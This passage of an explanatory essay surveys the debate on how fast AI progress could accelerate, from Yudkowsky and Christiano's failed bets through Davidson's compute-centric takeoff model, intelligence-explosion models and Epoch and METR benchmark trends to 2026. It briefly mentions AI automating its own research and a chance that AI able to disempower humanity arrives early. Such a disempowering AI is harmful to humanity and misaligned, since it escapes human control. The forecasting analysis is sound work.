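GPT-3 was a more recent example of the same problem. Language models had steadily improved at predicting the next word, but it was hard to predict which new abilities would appear as they improved, or when. Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a shell game. He said gradualists responded to jumps in visible abilities by pointing to a smooth underlying trend, then expected people to conclude that the visible abilities of powerful AI would improve smoothly too.

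Christiano replied that if gradualists could pick out the smooth curves only in hindsight, Yudkowsky should be able to win bets against them on curves named beforehand. Many curves might be expected to stay smooth, he argued, and a gradualist would be more confident than Yudkowsky about each of them. As an illustration, he suggested a batch of five possible surprises, with Yudkowsky giving each a 20% chance and Christiano giving each 5%.

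A *likelihood ratio* expresses the evidence from such a batch as how many times more probable the result is on one view than on the other. If the surprises are independent, the ratio is 2.4 in Christiano's favour when none of them happens, 2 in Yudkowsky's favour when one does, and nearly 10 in Yudkowsky's favour when two do. A couple of breaks would therefore be much stronger evidence against Christiano's view than a handful of smooth curves would be for it.

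Christiano's reply weakens the charge of hindsight, but Yudkowsky also had a reason to expect benchmark curves to stay smooth. He thought trends in particular technologies would often break down, and trends across several technologies would sometimes break upward when someone invented something like the transformer. But he expected a measure that people can aim at directly to stay on trend while losing its connection to what it was meant to track. Christiano answered that if neither money nor benchmarks captured what mattered, Yudkowsky should propose something that did.

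### Why they found so few bets

In late 2021, Yudkowsky summarized his own position as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly". The two forecasts are nearly the same until the world starts to end. Neither man claimed to know when a particular trend would break, so both started by extrapolating it.

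Several attempts to arrange a bet failed for this reason. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from first managing a task to surpassing the best people at it. But he worried that Christiano would find the same trend in the data and extrapolate it too. Cotra proposed betting on how many benchmark scores in a chosen set would rise faster than the growth in model size implied. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on what counted as a break from the trend.

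Yudkowsky's view did little to help him predict AlphaGo's success. He often cited AlphaGo as a shock to gradualists, but he had not disagreed when expert forecasters gave it a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Christiano objected that if their two methods give the same answers to every question before the end, neither man can claim the better track record.

Betting also favored Christiano, because signs of the world he expected, such as rapid growth driven by AI, could appear years before the end of the world, whereas most signs of the world Yudkowsky expected would come too late for anyone to collect. Apart from their odds on olympiad mathematics, the closest they came to an exception was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put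 the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years and 65% if it took longer, and he doubted that growth would speed up first.

Even this exception could not have done much to decide between the two views. If both men's figures answer the same question, Yudkowsky's probability of a proof before rapid growth was only 1.2 to 2 times Christiano's, and Christiano said soon afterwards that such a proof would not surprise him much.

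### A jump outside language models

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, revived the case for a sudden takeoff in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. He accepted that language models had improved gradually, but he expected superintelligence to come from a different paradigm, closer to the way the human brain learns. He cited the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists and can run on modest hardware.

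Byrnes's argument combines the missing idea with the sudden arrival of generality and does not require recursive self-improvement. Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating what people have written. An AI that had to work things out for itself would not have this advantage. Its early versions would be worse than the language models already on the market, so few people would pay attention to them. Byrnes thought that by the time such a system mattered at all, it would be nearly superintelligent, with perhaps no more than a few dozen person-years of research left to get there.

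This also responds to Christiano's argument from crowded fields, since an alternative to language models can remain neglected even as language models attract large amounts of money and talent. However, the view is very hard to test, because Byrnes predicts that the years before the jump will show steady progress in language models and little sign of their successor. The view would be wrong if language models, or systems developed from them step by step, reached superintelligence first.

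## The view that progress is continuous but very fast

People who hold this third view agree with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but they doubt that this leaves much time to react. Steep growth is enough to produce a takeoff of a few years or less, especially if it becomes steeper once AI does part of the research. Such a takeoff does not require discovering a missing idea or the sudden arrival of generality.

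*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, turned this view into a model. Christiano had measured takeoff by world output, but Davidson measured it by how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. He counted a task as automatable if organisations could profitably adapt to the AI within a year, whether or not they did, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone doing the task. He admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point, but it corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

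### From computing power to ability

Davidson combined the things that go into training an AI into one quantity, *effective compute*. For the largest training run at any given time,

**effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent**

The last two factors give the physical amount of computation. The first adjusts it for better algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips provide ten times as much effective compute. Because the factors multiply, moderate growth in each produces steep growth overall. If all three double in a year, effective compute rises eightfold.

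In Davidson's model, the share of tasks AI can do depends only on effective compute. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations, and training one able to do 20% of them would take 10³². The gap is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cover the gap, or about five steps. Extrapolating from the weak link between brain size and IQ in humans gives about two. But that comparison puts intelligence on a single scale, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, as Davidson points out in a companion post, also called *What a compute-centric framework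 says about AI takeoff speeds*. He notes that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work people did in 1700, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. If AI reaches 20% in a similar way, the remaining gap could be very wide.

### One pass of the feedback loop

As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it can do more of the research that raises effective compute. Suppose researchers without AI's help raise effective compute tenfold every two years, roughly Davidson's average for human investment alone. They would then take eight years to cross the four steps. Suppose also that AI can do 20% of research tasks at the start and another 20% after each step.

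At the start, the researchers hand 20% of their tasks to AI and move to the other 80%. Each remaining task gets 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much human labour, so research goes 1.25 times as fast, and the first tenfold step takes 1.6 years instead of two. The AI they train at the end of that step can do 40% of the tasks, so they begin the second pass by concentrating on the other 60%.

| Tenfold step | Research tasks AI can do | Speed of research | Years taken |
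|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Second | 40% | 1.67 | 1.2 |
| Third | 60% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 80% | 5 | 0.4 |

Crossing the whole gap now takes four years. The steps are all the same size, but each arrives sooner than the last.

This arithmetic omits some factors that would slow progress and one that would speed it up. Part of the growth in effective compute comes from spending, which AI researchers do not directly accelerate, and discoveries get harder to make. But AI can soon do far more work on the tasks it automates than people did. Davidson thought that automating half of all tasks could multiply output by two to eight, depending on how much the remaining human tasks limited overall output. For AI research, he guessed a speed-up of about 1.3 with 20% of tasks automated and 1.8 with 40%, close to the first two rows.

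### The three-year estimate

With Davidson's best guesses for every input, the full model gives a takeoff of about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five years if it does some. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn from a range of values. The median takeoff was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs gave a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years, and another tenth gave one longer than 12.5 years. The median fell below five years partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would already be doing much of it when takeoff begins. Davidson expected superintelligence to follow less than a year after full automation.

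After allowing for what the model omits, he kept the median at three years but widened the range to between about four months and 20 years. He put the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at about 15%, even if progress stayed entirely continuous.

The result depends most on how much effective compute full automation requires. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. The size of the gap matters almost as much. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because weaker systems arrive earlier and start helping with research.

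### What the view predicted for benchmarks

Davidson's model implies that if ability rises smoothly with effective compute, and effective compute grows faster as investment and automation increase, a broad measure of ability should follow a smooth curve that steepens over time. Individual benchmarks could still be solved at very different times, since he expected language models to solve some with about 10,000 times less computation than others. He did not forecast benchmark scores. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he explained that benchmarks usually measure particular systems on narrow tasks, and that he knew of no straightforward way to measure what all AI systems can do together.

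Most of the steepening comes late. The table gives the median number of years that three quantities take to double in Davidson's simulations.

| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Algorithmic efficiency | Computation per dollar | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Between ten and five years before full automation, the doubling time for algorithms shortens by only about a sixth. A benchmark record that ended five years before that point would therefore be little help in predicting whether the feedback loop would be strong.

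The frontier of Epoch's index has risen faster since 2024, as this view predicted, but AI systems doing AI research probably didn't cause the initial speedup. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of the company's approved code was in the low single digits in January 2025. That share had passed 80% by May 2026.

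Benchmark scores alone do little to separate Davidson's view from Christiano's, since Christiano also expected progress to speed up once AI contributed as much to research as people did. The two views differ more over how long the last stretch takes and how much the world changes before it. Christiano's best guess was that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before, while Davidson expected a couple of doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long. If AI took 15 years to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive work to being able to do all of it, and research sped up only slightly, that would count against Davidson's view and in favour of a slower gradualism.

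Comparing gains in ability with the inputs behind them would help distinguish Davidson's view from Yudkowsky's. On Davidson's view, a surge in ability should come with a surge in spending, better chips or an accumulation of algorithmic improvements. A model far above the curve without any of these would favour Yudkowsky's view. This test can become circular because researchers often estimate algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform. They could record a leap caused by one idea as a leap in effective compute and conclude that ability was still on the curve. The test works only if they also check whether the improvement came from many ideas or from one.

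### Missing ideas and missing delays

Davidson assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. This excludes much of what Yudkowsky expected, because the model leaves out methods that can do what older ones could not do at any scale. It also leaves out the brain-like successor to language models that Byrnes expects. The model assumes a smooth relation between effective compute and ability, so its smooth curves are not evidence that real progress will be smooth.

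Davidson acknowledged this limitation. He found the specific arguments for discontinuities unconvincing, but he put the chance of a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human range at about 6%. AI Impacts had used the same ten-year threshold. Mainly because of such jumps, he raised his probability of a takeoff in under a year by about ten percentage points.

Gradualists can object that the model's takeoff is too fast. The model has no delay between developing an AI and using it, workers move instantly to whatever tasks remain, and training data is not a separate input that could run short. Davidson thought that correcting for such frictions would make takeoff about 30% longer.

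Deployment delays would slow the use of AI in the economy more than in AI research, where companies face fewer regulations and no reluctant customers. If developers succeed in making AI act as intended, Davidson expected AI to take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, compared with about three years for the same change in what it is able to do. He also saw about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI added $3 trillion a year to the economy. In that case, Christiano would be right that weaker versions come first but wrong that they transform the world before stronger ones arrive.

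### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Davidson's later work focuses on software, since developers can use better algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI could dramatically speed up its own development without more chips. They considered two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power needed for experiments, and thought developers might find ways around both.

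Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, give the arithmetic for what happens after AI takes over all the research. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms. If doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run, then

**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)**

where *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. (Davidson's 2023 figure for software, which he based on research spending, was about 1.25.)

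The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of efficiency gains in training, whereas in 2023 Davidson cautiously assumed 2.5 years. On these assumptions, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by the end AI is progressing ten times as fast as at the start.

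These estimates are very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would fade rather than accelerate. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better algorithms may have depended on that growth. Limited evidence also suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they must.

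Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this family of models neglects how long each pass through the feedback loop takes. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Yet a frontier training run can take three months or more. Developers might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, but Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time per pass shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without that. He also notes that models of this kind usually describe AI becoming cheaper to run, not more intelligent, so they may understate what is possible.

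*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models chips and the wider economy. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. Tasks that AI cannot yet do don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. Ord's objection applies to the singularity itself, but it doesn't rule out a very steep rise before it.

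A much simpler model also predicts rapid acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and assumes computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Chan and colleagues judged in 2026 that automation had not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, and described progress over the previous few years as "rapid but largely steady".

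## GPT-4 and reasoning models against the trend

GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, are the 2023–2025 models most likely to have stood far above the earlier trend, if any did. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and reward, to work through long chains of thought before it answers. Epoch's index covers both GPT-4 and reasoning models, but it has little data on earlier models.

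### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI accurately forecast one aspect of GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it predict the next piece of text over and over, and its *loss* measures how wrong those predictions are. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that its researchers trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to the results:

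**final loss = a × C^b + c**

Here *C* is the computation used in training, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. Because *b* is negative, loss falls as computation grows. The researchers made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began and tested it on some of OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss almost exactly matched the forecast. They also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often it would solve exercises in a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

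GPT-4 was therefore not a discontinuity in loss, but loss is only a partial guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's report includes a task that requires judging whether a past bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. When OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models in November 2026, Yudkowsky repeated his old complaint about smooth curves, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

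Loss also does not reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A curve like OpenAI's therefore could not have forecast the reasoning models.

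### How many years GPT-4 was worth

GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored about 113. Converting that 13-point gap into years requires a rate of progress from before GPT-4. That rate is hard to find because the standard index starts in 2023 and, as Epoch AI notes, most benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored meaningfully had saturated before GPT-5 came out.

The best available rate comes from an Epoch AI analysis with entry rules relaxed to include models from December 2021 onwards. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024, with a 90% interval of 6 to 11. At that rate, 13 points is about 1.6 years of progress.

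But the yardstick measures only progress beyond the trend, and GPT-3.5 was already a year old when GPT-4 came out. In the extended data, the original GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8. Adding a year's progress to 118.6 gives 126.9, so GPT-4 was about a point below the trend. If GPT-3.5's true level was nearer 113, GPT-4 was 5 points above the trend, or about seven months early. Both results are far short of two years ahead of the trend, which would be 17 points at this rate.

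This calculation is partly circular, because GPT-4 is one of the models used to estimate the 8.3-point rate. A rate based only on earlier models would be better, but the earlier records all fall between December 2021 and March 2022. They rise from 104 to 118.6 in just over three months, which would imply an implausible 55 points a year. The scores are also imprecise, with 90% intervals of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 115 to 133 for GPT-4. The data could therefore hide a jump equal to a year or two of progress, but not one equal to ten years, which would be 83 points.

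After GPT-4, the frontier barely moved for nearly a year. The next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more. By then, any lead GPT-4 had over the trend was gone.

### How many years o1 was worth

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7. The best model without such training at the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. With non-reasoning models improving by 6 points a year, the gap is

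**(142.7 − 135.2) ÷ 6 = 1.25 years of progress**

o1's score is below the roughly 147 needed to meet Greenblatt's two-year threshold and far below the 195 needed to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The 90% intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 124.3 to 136.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Within those intervals, the gap could be as small as 4 points (eight months) or as large as 19 points (a little over three years). A two-year jump is therefore possible, but only if Gemini 2.0 Flash's true score is considerably lower than the index's estimate.

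Although o1's lead was small in years, it was probably more than noise. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models passes through 134.3 in mid-December 2024, and the 90% prediction interval for the next such model to set a record runs from 129.0 to 139.2. Even the low end of o1's interval lies above that range. By contrast, o1-mini had scored 136.6 in September, 4 points above the line but within the range predicted from the earlier trend.

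The table extends the old line to later record-setting models, using the line's unrounded slope of 6.4 points a year. It compares all scores after February 2025 with an extrapolation.

| Model | Release | Old line | Score | Years ahead of the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 132.6 | 136.6 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 134.3 | 142.7 | 1.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136.4 | 147.1 | 1.7 |
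| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138.4 | 150.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 140.6 | 155.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 143.7 | 162.5 | 2.9 |

By the end of 2025 the frontier was more than two years ahead of the old trend line, but no single model accounted for that lead. o1 raised the record by 6 points, and no later model up to Claude Fable 5 raised it by much more than 3. A change in slope looks like this when progress is measured against the old rate.

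The old rate averages two very different years. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Measured against the faster rate, o1's gap shrinks to about eight months. The faster second year also means that non-reasoning models had begun to improve more quickly before o1 existed.

### Four metrics and eight curves

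Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to determine whether progress sped up and what form the change took. It uses four metrics. The first is the index itself, extended back to GPT-3.5, and the second is the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combines several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the mock AIME, into one scale. The fourth is built from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

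The two purpose-built scales work much like the index. For the mathematics scale, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

**σ(a × (θ − b))**

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric. In the table, *t* is time and the other letters are constants that the fitting procedure chooses.

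| Curve | Score at time *t* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | No change of pace |
| Two lines | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A step and a change of slope |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with a second slope if the data justify it | A change of slope |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow, continuous acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Continuous acceleration |
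| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Continuous acceleration |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Continuous, increasingly rapid acceleration |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Acceleration to infinity at a fixed date |

A curve with more constants can usually fit past scores better, so Epoch used *expanding-window cross-validation* to judge the curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. For the index, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed the later scores. It then added the next data point and repeated the process. Epoch had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

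Epoch also checked how sensitive the curve rankings were to the data by leaving out one observation, or one block of observations, at a time. It counted any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. The main conclusions held whether Epoch used record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three companies, or either of two daily versions of the record.

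Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described progress on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics scale. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several continuously accelerating curves also described individual metrics well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at a setting like WeirdML's, which allows few attempts and no tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three metrics are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. If WeirdML is representative of work outside those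 areas, the acceleration is narrower than it appears from the index.

The success of the two lines depends partly on hindsight. Epoch chose its eight candidates in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had arrived. Nobody could have drawn the second line in June 2024, so a forecaster who trusted trends then would have missed the change.

### A step, a bend or a single curve

The data are consistent with a break in the rate of progress in 2024, a small jump in level, or no break at all.

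On the first description, the frontier's yearly gain roughly doubled, from 6 points to 14, and stayed there. This is the most important claim for forecasting, because a lasting change in slope eventually outweighs any modest step. But the faster gain might have come from developers raising their spending on reinforcement learning from very little to about as much as they spend on pretraining. If so, it should fade once the two are level, and the episode will have been a step spread over a couple of years. Epoch's line for reasoning models stayed straight from September 2024 to June 2026, so the gain showed no sign of fading by then.

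The step is easier to measure. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the older line at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. In Grace's historical cases, a step like this often came with a steeper slope, though this one would be too small to appear in her list.

A single accelerating curve fitted to the whole period shows no discontinuity. That curve was already steepening in 2023, and o1 looks early only against a straight line, much as the *Great Eastern* looks hundreds of years early only against an exponential. Davidson's model implies such an accelerating curve. He could also point out that the gain did not come from a single idea applied to unchanged resources, because several inputs changed within a few months, as developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer.

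Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to data from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting bend fell on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out. The 90% interval for the bend, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before that release. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, with an interval of 13 to 18 for the later figure. When Epoch resampled the data, the bent line beat a straight one in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra constants. Epoch did not test the bent line against a smooth exponential.

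That early date is weaker evidence against a break at o1 than it appears. The two segments of the fitted line have to meet, so they can't represent a step. If scores stepped up in September 2024 and then rose faster, the fitted line would have to bend earlier to reach the new level. Epoch's two separate lines, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, which shows the size of this effect. A bend in April is therefore roughly what a step in September would produce. One would also expect it if the rapid improvement of non-reasoning models during 2024 was the start of a gradual acceleration.

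None of the three descriptions implies a large jump in 2024. They differ on whether an observer with good data could have predicted the change, which bears more on how useful trend-based forecasts are than on how large any leap was.

### The trend in 2026

Progress in 2026 was less even. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the reasoning trend in June, but no model beat it over the next two months, and by mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the earlier reasoning trend, but caution that it is "just one data point".

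The trend Epoch fitted in September projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the top of that interval. Its 6-point lead over the trend equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year, well short of a two-year jump. By November, Epoch had also revised GPT-6 Astra's score from 166 to 169, a change half the size of that lead.

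Anthropic's own version of the index, based on its internal benchmarks, shows a clearer break. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that on this index Claude Mythos, revealed in spring 2026, represented about six months of progress in two. When an outside analysis converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale, the same model was roughly on trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and an unusually large training run. He doubted that AI's help with research could fully explain the result, estimating that it had sped up overall progress by only about a fifth. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also found that progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR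 thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts that continued into late 2026. nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier, and says Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation of the 2025 change doesn't require a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

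Epoch's scores support the part about Anthropic. Its best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. OpenAI's rate of improvement much more than doubled. Its best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months between GPT-4 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then by about 16 a year. o1 was more than six years ahead of OpenAI's own earlier trend. That figure depends heavily on a rate estimated from a 3-point gain between imprecisely measured models, and competitors had already overtaken GPT-4o. Still, it shows that a jump can look much smaller when compared with the whole field's record instead of one company's.

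OpenAI's loss data contain a much larger break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would put loss more than four years ahead of the old trend. The index has had no comparable break. Its frontier rose from 156 in February 2026 to 174 in November, about 1.7 times the pace of the reasoning trend, and much of that excess comes from one model, Claude Fable 5.2.

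Loss had been falling unusually slowly, which makes the new rate look more dramatic. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop in loss is a catch-up and should slow once the backlog is used up. The measurement may also be unreliable, because OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into pieces, which can affect the scores.

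Even a real surge in pretraining would explain only part of any rise in the index. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with published weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Among those with equal pretraining loss, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast as the best scores across the whole group, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether the same holds for models whose weights the leading companies have not published.

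## Agent benchmarks and the length of tasks AI can do

Many benchmarks score a model's answers to questions. In an *agent* benchmark, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through a task on its own over many steps, running code, reading the errors and trying again. The takeoff dispute is largely about AI that can carry out long projects, especially AI research, so agent benchmarks come closer to testing the relevant abilities.

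### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, and METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted them. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks without a human time, the researchers estimated how long a person would take.

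Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The curve METR fits to the results is logistic:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

METR gave GPT-5, for example, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points fix β at about 0.81. The table applies the resulting curve to five of METR's tasks.

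| Task | Human time | GPT-5's predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds | 99.8% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 67% |
| Make a trading program up to 30 times faster with custom graphics-chip code | 8 hours | 26% |

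These are averages for tasks of each length, and success rates vary widely between individual tasks. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's chance of success on a particular task can therefore be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon.

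*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) highlights the wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Taken literally, GPT-5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

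### From seven months to four

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, compared with 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues reported is more exactly 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the pace hardly depends on the success rate chosen. But o3 was already further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain.

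Time horizons probably grew faster from 2024 onward, though the first estimates used only seven frontier models. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days from the models of 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025 because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. By then, several training runs had been much bigger than GPT-4's, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps from any of them.

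In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks, including more long ones. On this version, horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024, consistent with the steeper trend Epoch fitted to reasoning models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already describes the new suite as nearly saturated.

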